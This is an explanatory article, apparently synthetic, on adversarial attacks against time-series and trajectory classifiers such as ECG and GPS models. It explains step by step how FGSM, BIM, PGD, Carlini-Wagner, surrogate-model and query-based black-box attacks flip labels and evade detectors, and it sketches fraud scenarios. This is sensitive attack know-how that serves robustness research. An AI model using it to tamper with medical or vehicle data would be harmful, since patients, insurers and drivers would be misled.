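# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations of time series and vehicle trajectories, and how their invisibility is measured

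## What is a sequence classifier, and what does it mean to fool one invisibly?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns images, where adding faint noise to a photograph can change the label a neural network gives it. Similar changes can fool models that classify sequences of numbers, such as heartbeat recordings, a household's electricity readings or the GPS track of a taxi. Papers usually call these changes "imperceptible", but they are less clear about who can't perceive them, and the word can refer to several different claims.

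### Sequences and trajectories

A time series is an ordered list of real numbers, X = [x₁, x₂, …, x_T], where T is the length. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019), an early study of such attacks, uses this definition. The order usually comes from time, but researchers also use the term for data ordered in other ways, such as the paper's example of a spectrograph of coffee beans.

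One example of a sequence is a single heartbeat from ECG200, a public dataset of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). *Accuracy Improvement for Fully Convolutional Networks via Selective Augmentation* (2021) describes each series as 96 numbers covering one beat, labeled either normal or myocardial infarction (a heart attack), called "abnormal" here. RDocumentation's *ecg200* page lists 133 normal beats and 67 abnormal ones, and notes that the unit of time between samples is unknown.

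This heartbeat is a univariate series, which has one number at each time step, while a multivariate series has several. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) includes a set of five-second heart-sound recordings split into frequency bands, with one number per band at each time step. An attacker can alter more numbers in a multivariate series but also has more relationships between them to preserve.

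Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Data Management and Mining*, define a trajectory as a chronological sequence of points, each recording an object's location at a given moment. They distinguish dense trajectories, such as a vehicle's GPS log, from sparse ones, such as a traveller's check-ins. A dense log shows the object's speed at nearly every step, while a sparse one leaves the speed unknown over long stretches. Formally, a trajectory is a multivariate time series, but its values are real places, with a road or a river at them, and an object with mass had to travel from each one to the next.

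### What the classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes in a sequence and returns a label. The heartbeat classifier takes in 96 numbers and computes two raw scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. If the logits are 2.0 for normal and 0.5 for abnormal, the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.18, and the label is "normal". An attacker can change the label by making the abnormal score only slightly higher than the normal one.

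Training sets the model's scoring rule. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), a supervised learning algorithm receives examples with their correct labels and adjusts the model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. One common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. For the heartbeat above, the loss is 0.20 if the beat is really normal and 1.70 if it is abnormal.

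The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. Training uses the slopes for the model's internal parameters to adjust them and reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the slopes for the 96 input values, which show whether raising or lowering the curve at each point would make the model more wrong.

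Researchers often z-normalise each series first, which means subtracting its mean from every value and dividing by its standard deviation. The result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, explain the reason for doing this with GunPoint, a dataset of actors' hand movements used to classify whether the hand holds a gun. If the camera zoomed in between sessions, or an actor wore higher heels, the raw values would change even if the gesture stayed the same, and z-normalisation removes that change. It also changes the unit in which a perturbation is measured. In a z-normalised heartbeat, a change of 0.1 is a tenth of that beat's standard deviation, not a tenth of a millivolt. A change of 0.1 can therefore be a different voltage in two patients, and someone who has only the normalised file cannot convert it back.

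The archive that Dau and colleagues describe supplies much of the test data in this field, including ECG200. It began in 2002 with 16 datasets and had grown to 128 by the 2018 expansion. Each dataset has a fixed division into training and test series, so anyone can reproduce a result exactly. Critics object that the series are unrealistically tidy because they are equal in length, aligned, and each belong to exactly one class, with no option for "none of these". The alignment also helps an attacker, who knows where each heartbeat starts.

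Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose predicted label changes as the attacker wants. A targeted attack must produce a particular label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. With two classes, the two are equivalent. In *ECGadv*, a study of attacks on heart-rhythm classifiers, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) attacked only recordings that the model had classified correctly, so the denominator excludes the model's existing errors. Other papers report the fall in accuracy over the whole test set. If a model gets 90 of 100 heartbeats right and an attack flips 45 of those, the success rate is 50% and accuracy falls from 90% to 45%. ECG200 has only 100 test heartbeats, so each one accounts for one percentage point of accuracy.

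Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. *ReLATE+* (2025), a paper on defending time-series classifiers, adds the model's parameters and gradients. NIST calls white-box assumptions very strong, but says the main reason to study these attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Some attacks don't fit neatly into either category. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce perturbations, and its basic version needs the target model's gradients during training but not afterwards.

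### Five things "imperceptible" can mean

If x is the original heartbeat and δ is the perturbation, a list of 96 small changes, then the altered heartbeat is x + δ. The attacker keeps δ within a norm bound, or budget, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm is some measure of the overall size of δ. In the most common version, setting ε = 0.1 means that no single sample may change by more than 0.1. Baronov and colleagues state the problem in this form and add that attacks on sequences must also account for smoothness and physical plausibility.

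Definitions of an adversarial example differ in what they require beyond a changed prediction. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues require only that the predicted label changes and that the norm of the perturbation stays within ε. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, want the altered ECG to keep its true label and still look like a real input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) treats the limit to small perturbations as a restriction that researchers chose and that does not capture real security concerns.

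At least five claims are in play:

- The norm is small. A computer can check this without showing anything to anyone.
- The altered sequence is indistinguishable in a pair: a viewer who sees it beside the original cannot tell which is which.
- It is plausible alone: a viewer who sees only the altered sequence does not suspect it.
- It is label-preserving: a human expert gives it the same class as the original.
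- For a vehicle, it is feasible: a real vehicle could drive the path within its limits of speed, acceleration and turning.

None of these properties guarantees the others. A small norm, for example, does not guarantee that a change is hard to see. Chen and colleagues plotted two lists of values between −1 and 1, which differed by 0.1 in a few places, first as grey strips and then as line curves. The differences were more prominent in the curves, which is how ECGs are drawn. Han and colleagues found that standard norm-bounded attacks leave square steps in an ECG that no heart would produce. A small norm also does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. If the feature a cardiologist looks for is smaller than ε, a perturbation within that bound can erase it.

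A change can also pass the pair test while exceeding the norm budget. If we add 0.5 to all 96 samples of a heartbeat and plot the original and the altered copy on axes fitted to each, the two curves look identical, although the change is five times a budget of 0.1. A recording that passes the pair test can still look implausible. If an electrode slipped during the original recording, the altered copy has the same fault, and a viewer may distrust both.

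Plausibility alone is compatible with a completely different diagnosis. Chen and colleagues discuss what they call a substitution attack, in which somebody replaces the victim's ECG with another person's ECG of the desired class. The replacement looks genuine because it is genuine. A cardiologist would nonetheless give it a different label, and its distance from the original is large. It can even pass the pair test, read literally, since a viewer with two real heartbeats has no way of saying which one is the replacement. (Chen and colleagues point out that a system could catch the swap by checking the patient's earlier recordings, because ECGs are often as individual as fingerprints.)

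The reverse case is a normal heartbeat covered in fine, jagged noise. Any cardiologist can see the noise but will probably still call the beat normal. A milder version of this occurred in Chen and colleagues' own study, where cardiologists kept their labels but thought the subtle disturbances might be instrument noise. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that nobody noticed the perturbation.

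A vehicle's altered trajectory must also be physically possible to drive, and a plot may not show when it isn't. If a car travels at 15 metres per second and records one GPS point each second, moving a single point ten metres forward along the road shifts it by a fifth of a millimetre on a 1:50,000 map. That is less than the width of the line, so the two tracks look the same. But the car now covers 25 metres in one second and 5 in the next, which means braking at about twice the acceleration of gravity, more than an ordinary car can manage. To exclude such paths, *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) bounds speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes. A path within these limits can still look suspicious, such as that of a van circling the same roundabout thirty times.

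Authors often judge whether a perturbation is visible by looking at a plot themselves. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a classifier of sensor traces from a particle accelerator. A bounded perturbation changed the predicted class over a short stretch, and the paper describes the rest of the trace as "visually and semantically unchanged". That judgement may well be right, but it comes from a qualitative look at one trace and was not tested with viewers.

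### Who looks, and who wants to alter the data

Which of the five claims matters depends on who or what reads the altered series. Chen and colleagues imagine a cardiologist with a financial motive who alters patients' ECGs to get them past an insurance company's checking system. A program reads these ECGs first, and a person reviews them only if somebody pulls the file. They also imagine a hacker who intercepts recordings on their way from a household monitor or a wearable patch to a diagnosis service in the cloud. A physician might later see the altered trace, most likely without the original. Another attacker injects electrical interference near the patient while the device is recording, without touching the file or knowing exactly when the measurement begins.

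Han and colleagues also list as targets pacemakers and defibrillators that act on an ECG, clinical trials that somebody wants to bias, and insurance claims. How realistic such attacks are is debatable. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), which covers a later version of the same research, reports that the researchers acknowledged a hacker would find it difficult to repeat the attack on data from a real device.

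Outside medicine, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues mention electricity thieves who falsify their consumption data, and people responsible for road hazards who tamper with the sensors that would expose them. In their coffee example, a food test is fooled into classifying cheap Robusta beans as Arabica. It is not obvious that any human expert could identify the bean from the curve. If none can, nobody can judge by looking at the curve whether a perturbation is "label-preserving", and the true class has to be determined from the beans themselves.

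Few of these viewers would have the original for comparison, and any who did could detect a change of any size by subtracting one file from the other. Han and colleagues therefore recommend systems that certify that nobody has tampered with the data since the device recorded it. The pair test is visually demanding, but it poorly represents what a cardiologist or an insurer usually sees.

*ST-iFGSM* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies models that check whether a vehicle's GPS track came from the driver who claims it. Ride-hailing companies can use them to catch unauthorised drivers, and car insurers to catch people whom the policy does not cover. Unlike a patient whose ECG is recorded, a driver who wants to cheat can do so by choosing a different route. In one of the paper's examples, an uninsured driver passes the check by detouring through the school area that the insured driver goes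 through every day. The track is unedited, and it is feasible because a car drove it. If an attacker edits the log afterwards instead, Hu and colleagues warn that a norm-bounded change can easily put GPS points off the road.

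## How does a small change flip the classifier's answer?

Small random edits to a recording rarely change the classifier's label, because their effects on its scores mostly cancel out. The standard attacks instead calculate whether raising or lowering each value would make the classifier more wrong, then move all the values in those directions at once.

### Why tiny changes add up

The easiest classifier to analyse is a linear one, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a 96-sample heartbeat x, the score is

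w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₆x₉₆

Suppose a positive score means "normal" and a negative score means "abnormal". A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no sample may change by more than ε, the attacker lowers the score most by subtracting ε wherever the weight is positive and adding ε wherever it is negative. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For 96 samples, with ε = 0.1 and an average absolute weight of 0.05, the score falls by 96 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.48, though each sample contributes only 0.005 on average.

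A drop of 0.48 flips the label only if the original score was below 0.48. If the score is the gap between the two logits, the classifier gives a heartbeat with a score of 0.40 a 60% probability of being normal. The attack lowers the score to −0.08, and the label becomes "abnormal" with a probability of 52%. The heartbeat in the earlier example had logits of 2.0 and 0.5, so its score would drop from 1.5 to 1.02 and its label would not change. Flipping that label would take an ε of more than 0.31.

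Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.05 and each sample moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the expected change in the score is zero and its standard deviation is about 0.05. The calculated perturbation changes the score by roughly ten times that standard deviation (exactly √96 times), though it is no bigger at any sample. A classifier that stays accurate with a noisy electrode can therefore still be easy to attack.

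Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument about image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For an input with n values and an average absolute weight of m, the score can shift by εmn, so the effect grows with the length of the input while the change to any one value stays at ε. At the same average weight, the score would shift by 0.12 for a 24-step series and by 2.5 for a 500-step series. This comparison is rough, because training may give longer inputs smaller weights.

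Their classifier of handwritten digits got 89.4% of adversarial examples wrong, and it still got 86.2% wrong after they trained it on digits with random noise of the same size. Adversarial training, which means training on digits with calculated perturbations and the correct labels, reduced the error to 17.9%.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. They listed the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time, among the designs that behave in very linear ways. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity between an input and its adversarial version than in a random direction, and concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016),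 Carlini and Wagner had found that the logit of the attacker's chosen class rises almost in a straight line on the way to the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight from end to end. Both come from image classifiers, and it's not obvious how far either applies to heartbeats.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

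A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but its gradient can serve the same purpose near a given input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where L is the loss, y is the heartbeat's label and ∇ₓL is the list of 96 slopes. The attacker runs the heartbeat through the network, works backwards through the layers to get the slopes, keeps only their signs, and multiplies by ε. If the first three slopes are 0.8, −0.02 and 0.3, the first three changes are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired label into the loss and subtracts the result instead of adding it.

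The sign function discards the size of each sample's influence, so the second sample changes as much as the first despite having a fortieth of its influence. That makes sense if the only rule is a cap on the largest change (the L∞ norm), because any unused allowance is wasted. However, neighbouring samples can move in opposite directions, which adds a jump of up to 0.2 between them. Smoothed attacks exist largely to avoid these jumps.

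FGSM can also overshoot. It measures the slope of the loss at the original heartbeat and then takes one full-sized step, but the slope may change along the way. If the loss rises for the first 0.03 and then falls, a step of 0.1 can leave the classifier more confident in the right answer than before.

### Many steps: BIM and PGD

The remedy is to take small steps and measure the slope again after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts from x⁰ = x and repeats

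xᵏ⁺¹ = clip( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)) )

where α is the step size and "clip" pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. If a sample started at 0.80 and ε is 0.1, it must end between 0.70 and 0.90. With α = 0.01, it can reach either limit in ten steps, or it can turn back halfway if the slope changes sign. Many samples therefore end up with changes smaller than ε, which FGSM almost never produces.

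Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually starts from a random point within the allowed range, and often restarts from several. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated every such attack as an attempt at one problem: find the δ in a permitted set that makes the loss as large as possible. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found many different adversarial examples, but the final losses were all similar. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. (Papers use the names loosely, and "iterative FGSM", or iFGSM, usually means BIM.)

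The algorithm works with any set of permitted changes, so the choice of set is supposed to keep the changes invisible. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set to capture which images look alike. They used the L∞ limit and wrote that richer measures of similarity were an important direction for research.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the budget and try to do as much damage as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and searched for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. Their attack minimises

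‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and f measures how far the classifier still is from answering t. For a heartbeat with two classes and "abnormal" as the target, f is the normal logit minus the abnormal logit, or zero once the abnormal logit is at least as high. In the example with logits of 2.0 and 0.5, it starts at 1.5. The constant c sets the balance. If c is too small, the search leaves the heartbeat almost untouched and the label never flips, while if it is too large, the search rushes to flip the label and accepts a needlessly big change. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest c that worked, using 20 rounds of search with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each. That is as many as 200,000 gradient calculations for one input, where FGSM needs one.

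The best of the seven versions of f tested produced perturbations about a third the size of the worst version's. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, was the worst. One reason is that its slope is tiny when the classifier is very confident and then grows steeply, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

The attack has to be adapted for time series because it relies on pixels having a fixed range. Carlini and Wagner scale every pixel to between 0 and 1 and replace x + δ with ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the result is always a valid pixel value. Kurakin and colleagues' clipping rule likewise keeps each pixel between 0 and 255, as well as within ε of its original value.

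A z-normalised heartbeat has no natural minimum or maximum value at each sample. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues clip only to the ε limit when they run BIM on time series. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents the software they adapted, describes clipping to an input range as optional. A version of the Carlini-Wagner attack in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) requires such a range because its formula includes a minimum and a maximum value. For these limits, the attacker could use the lowest and highest readings in the training data or the physical limits of the sensor, and the choice affects which perturbations count as valid.

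The missing range also affects what ε means. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' image examples, ε was 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, which gives some reason to expect that nobody will see the change. There is no comparable reason to expect a change of 0.1 standard deviations in a heartbeat to go unnoticed.

### What happened on the UCR archive

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2019, applying FGSM and BIM to 85 datasets from the UCR archive. They attacked ResNet, a network whose nine convolutional layers slide short filters along the series to pick out local shapes. They set ε to 0.1 "heuristically", following the image papers. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%.

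The drop in accuracy varied widely around the average. On Coffee, FGSM cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, and on Ham, a set of food spectra, BIM cut it from 80% to 21%. Neither attack lowered accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, but ResNet was right only 30% of the time there before the attacks, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Three of the six hardest datasets to attack were simulated. The paper suggests that this is because people designed the simulated classes around obvious shapes, which is plausible but untested.

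The network was harder to fool on short series, as the linear argument predicts. ItalyPowerDemand has only 24 steps and was the second-hardest dataset for both attacks. In the example that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plot, FGSM succeeded only once ε reached 0.3. FordA has 500 measurements of engine noise per series, and the attacks reduced accuracy there by 57.9% and 70.2%. As ε grew on FordA, BIM brought accuracy close to zero, while FGSM overshot and stopped fooling the network.

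In the same study, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested transfer, which is when a perturbation made for one model also fools another. They gave the series they had altered to fool ResNet to a second network, FCN (fully convolutional network). FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2% with the FGSM series and 42.8% with the BIM series. An attacker who can't see inside a model may thus be able to build a similar one and use perturbations made for it to fool the original.

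ResNet and FCN are similar models. Both slide filters of lengths 8, 5 and 3 along the series, and both were trained on the same data. These results are good evidence that perturbations transfer between models this similar, but they provide little evidence about whether perturbations would transfer to a recurrent network trained on another hospital's recordings.

### Attacking a copy

Some classifiers have no gradient. A long-standing example is the nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping (DTW), which measures the distance between two series after stretching or compressing time to align them. The classifier copies the label of the training series closest to the new one, so there is no loss function to differentiate.

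Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, got round this by training a neural network to imitate the classifier. In the black-box version, the attack works as follows:

1. Give the target classifier some series from the same task and record only the labels it returns.
2. Train a small convolutional network, the "student", to return the same labels.
3. Train a second network, the generator, to alter series so that the student gives a chosen label. The generator receives each series along with the student's gradient, and its loss penalises both large changes and failure to fool the student.
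4. Send the altered series to the original classifier.

The attacker does not need the target's training data. Karim and colleagues trained the student and generator on half of each UCR test set and tested the generator on the other half.

The attacks targeted DTW and FCN on 42 datasets of sensor and medical recordings, and an adversarial example counted only if the classifier had been right about the original. Direct attacks on FCN, which used its own gradient, produced by far the most adversarial examples. The first half of the ECG200 test set holds about 50 heartbeats. A direct attack on FCN found 25 adversarial examples there, while attacks through the student model found 4 for FCN and 8 for DTW. Some of the heartbeats already belonged to the class the attacker wanted, so these counts somewhat understate the success rate.

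The paper reports that all 42 datasets were vulnerable, but this depended on the settings. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks found no adversarial examples until Karim and colleagues changed the target class, and even then the two attacks on DTW found only 9 and 3. The paper also contradicts itself on whether black-box attacks worked better against FCN or DTW. The counts for individual datasets are mostly lower for FCN.

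The size of the changes matters more for invisibility. In Karim and colleagues' black-box attack on FCN, the mean squared change for ECG200 was 0.138. On z-normalised data, that is a typical change of about 0.37 standard deviations per time point, nearly four times the largest change that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed at any point. A change that large could well be visible in a plotted heartbeat, although Karim and colleagues call the attack's perturbations "indiscernible".

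### Estimating the gradient by asking questions

An attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities, and not just its labels, doesn't need a copy. The attacker can raise one sample slightly, submit the series again and see how much the loss changes:

slope at step t ≈ (loss after raising xₜ by η − loss before) / η

A full estimate takes one query for every value in the series, on top of the first. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on UWave, a gesture dataset with 315 steps in three channels. Each full estimate there would take 945 queries beyond the first, which would be impractical against a service that charges for queries or limits their rate.

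Older methods save queries by moving all the values at once in random directions and averaging the results. Ding and colleagues argue that this fails for complicated models, using the function x₁ · x₂ as an example. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the true slopes are 3 and 2. Raising x₁ while lowering x₂ by the same amount gives estimates of 1 and −1, so the second has the wrong sign, while moving each value separately gives the right answer. But the linear function 3x₁ + 2x₂ would produce the same error, so the example does not show that complicated models are the cause. It shows that single joint probes are noisy, and averaging more of them would remove the noise.

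BlackTreeS, the attack by Ding and colleagues, estimates slopes one value at a time, but only at the most influential positions. To find them, it splits the series into a few large blocks, shifts each block as a whole and keeps the ones that affect the loss most. It then splits those into smaller blocks and repeats until it reaches single steps. For the 96-sample heartbeat, a search that splits each block into four and keeps the best two each time would test 4 blocks of 24 samples, then 8 blocks of 6, then 8 blocks of one or two, and finally up to 4 single samples. This would take at most 24 queries, compared with 96 for testing every sample separately. The search can miss a block in which two strong effects cancel each other out. In their tests on UWave, it identified the most influential positions with 81% to 88% accuracy, compared with 92% to 96% for testing every position separately.

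BlackTreeS also limits how many values it changes, a count known as the L0 norm. It begins with 20 positions, adds more if the label has not flipped, and stops at 100. No value may change by more than 0.3, a cap common in earlier attacks on time series. Ding and colleagues kept the number of altered positions low to evade an automatic detector, which caught 14.3% of BlackTreeS's series on UWave and 91.8% of those from the best competing black-box attack. A person might still notice the changes, since a few isolated spikes in an otherwise clean curve may be easier to see than a faint ripple along all of it.

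The attack was targeted, with eight possible labels. It succeeded on 57.5% of the UWave series on average, with a rate of 100% against a plain convolutional network but only 27.3% against an LSTM. The best earlier black-box method averaged 52.3%, with 19.3% against the LSTM. On the 88 test series, the new attack fooled the LSTM 24 times and the earlier method 17 times.

Attacking a copy succeeded much less often in the same experiment, averaging 10.9%. The success rate was 33% against the plain convolutional network and 2.3% against one of the two recurrent networks. Compared with the results for ResNet and FCN, these rates suggest that transfer depends heavily on how closely the copy resembles the target, although a targeted attack with eight classes is also harder.

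### Why recurrent networks seemed harder

A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, reads a series one step at a time and carries a running summary, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. It uses the final state to choose a label. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) argues that this loop prevents an attacker from differentiating the model directly. The attacker can unfold the loop into a chain with one copy of the network for each step, but the paper says this is slow and scales badly to long series. Its attack, also called TSFool, therefore avoids the gradient.

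A white-box attacker can target a recurrent network directly, because developers normally train these networks by unfolding the loop, and the attacker can reuse that calculation. Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, ran FGSM, BIM and PGD on several recurrent networks. In their one classification task, detecting from brain recordings whether a person's eyes were open, FGSM cut an LSTM's accuracy from 82% to 59%. A simple recurrent network lost the least accuracy of the seven models, falling from 75% to 65%, even though the abstract names it as one of the most vulnerable. The comparison between models isn't very reliable, because Galib and Bashyal varied ε between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the model and attack. FGSM also beat both iterative attacks on most models, the reverse of the UCR results, which suggests that the iterative attacks were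 badly tuned.

Ding and colleagues offer a different explanation. Recurrent networks multiply values together and pass them through curved functions many times over, so their slopes can be steep and change quickly. Estimates from queries then become unreliable. Their mathematical result supports this only loosely, because it gives an upper limit on the error, and a higher limit does not mean that the actual error is larger. Their experiments also show the same gap when the attacker has exact gradients. White-box PGD succeeded on about 22% of series against the two recurrent networks and 58% against the plain convolutional one. So poor estimates cannot be the whole story. (PGD itself may not have been at its best here, given that a black-box method reached 100% on the same convolutional network.)

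### Learning to attack: GENADA

BIM and PGD repeat their whole calculation for every new series. GENADA, which Baronov and colleagues published in August 2026, does most of the work in advance. They train a generator G against a fixed classifier until its output reliably pushes the classifier towards the wrong one of two labels. During training the perturbation is

δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

which keeps every change within ε and still has a usable slope. Once training ends, they replace tanh with the sign function so that every value moves by the full ε. The attacker then needs a single pass through the generator for each new series, whereas the iFGSM attack in their experiments needed ten rounds of gradient calculation. A second version, iGENADA, applies the generator repeatedly in smaller steps. Baronov and colleagues report that the two versions were the fastest attacks they tested. That speed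 excludes the training, which took up to 200 passes through the data, so it pays off only for someone who wants to attack many series.

They tested three classifiers: an LSTM, a convolutional network called ResCNN, and PatchTST, a transformer that cuts the series into segments and learns how they relate. The datasets were PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint and Strawberry (food spectra). The table gives the percentage of series whose predicted label changed.

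| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | iFGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
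| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

The older iFGSM had the highest success rate in six of the nine rows. Its average was 80%, compared with 74% for iGENADA, 71% for GENADA and 48% for FGSM. The generated attacks had an advantage because their figures show the best result among several generator designs. The measure counts any changed label as a success, even if the attack corrects a label the classifier had originally got wrong.

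The first row is relevant to the puzzle about recurrent networks. The LSTM on PowerCons looks very robust if iFGSM is the only attack considered, since it changed just 11.3% of the labels. But iGENADA changed 67.4%, and even the one-step FGSM changed more than iFGSM. The network was not hard to fool, but following its gradient step by step was a poor way to do it. A low success rate from one attack can therefore reflect a weakness in the attack rather than a robust network. The result also seems to conflict with Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, although this version of iFGSM did not use random restarts.

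All these rates are for ε between 0.3 and 0.4, three to four times the ε in the 2019 UCR experiments. By the linear calculation at the start of this section, that is about enough to flip the confidently classified heartbeat that did not flip at 0.1. Baronov and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM and iFGSM often left visible jagged traces at this strength, and that GENADA sometimes did too.

A third version needs the classifier's gradients only once. Baronov and colleagues run iFGSM on the training series, store the perturbations and train a generator to copy them. On Strawberry, the largest of the datasets, the best copies fooled the classifier nearly as often as the originals. They did worse on GunPoint, which has only 50 training series. Baronov and colleagues present GENADA as suitable for black-box attacks because it worked when the generator and the classifier had different designs. But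 the basic generator still learned from that classifier's gradients, so this is weaker evidence than fooling a classifier that wasn't used in its training.

PatchTST, published in 2023, is the most recent of the three target classifiers. Baronov and colleagues used S4, another modern sequence model, only to generate perturbations. They describe HIVE-COTE 2.0, which combines several kinds of classifier, as a strong alternative to neural networks, but they did not attack it.

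## What does a norm bound guarantee, and what does it leave out?

A norm bound limits how much the values in a series can change. Whether anyone notices the changes also depends on where they fall, the shape of the original curve there, and the size of the plot. Researchers still use the bound as a proxy for invisibility. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), which attacks a classifier together with the method that explains its decisions, caps the L∞ norm "to ensure it is not easily detectable".

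### Four ways to measure size

Three of the four common measures come from one formula. For a perturbation δ with n values,

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

- **L1** (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker can spend the whole budget at one time step or spread it over all of them.
- **L2** (p = 2) is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two series. Squaring makes one large change expensive and many small ones cheap.
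- **L∞** is the limit as p grows, which equals the largest single change. Every time step can move by the full budget.
- **L0** is a count of the values that changed, and mathematicians don't strictly consider it a norm. A budget of 3 lets an attacker alter three time steps by any amount at all.

An L∞ bound of 0.1 on the z-normalised 96-sample heartbeat lets each sample change by up to 0.1. If every sample changes by the full 0.1, the perturbation's L2 norm is √(96 × 0.1²) = 0.98, a tenth of the heartbeat's own L2 norm of √96 = 9.8. But a single spike of 0.98 has the same L2 norm, as do many other shapes.

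| Perturbation of a 96-sample series | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample raised by 0.1 | 96 | 9.6 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Samples moved up and down by 0.1 in turn | 96 | 9.6 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 24 neighbouring samples raised by 0.2 | 24 | 4.8 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| One sample raised by 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An L2 budget of 0.98 permits all four perturbations. An L∞ budget of 0.1 rules out the plateau and the spike but allows the sawtooth. An L0 budget of 1 allows only the spike, which is probably the easiest of the four to see. Wang and colleagues considered the number of altered time steps an insufficient measure of imperceptibility, and complained that it was the only one designed for adversarial time series.

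### Order and position

The first two rows of the table have the same values in every column, although one perturbation is a flat offset and the other is a sawtooth. Changing the signs or the order of a perturbation's entries doesn't change its norm. Villmann and Lange (2015), in *A Comment on the Functional LTSp-Measure Regarding the Norm Properties*, point out that the value stays the same if you swap the entries at any two positions. Repeated swaps can put the entries in any order.

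Suppose an attacker raises the first 48 samples of the heartbeat by 0.1 and lowers the last 48 by 0.1. The perturbation has one jump of 0.2, in the middle. If the attacker reorders the same 96 changes so that they alternate, the perturbation has 95 jumps of 0.2 and the curve looks like a saw blade, but all four measures are unchanged.

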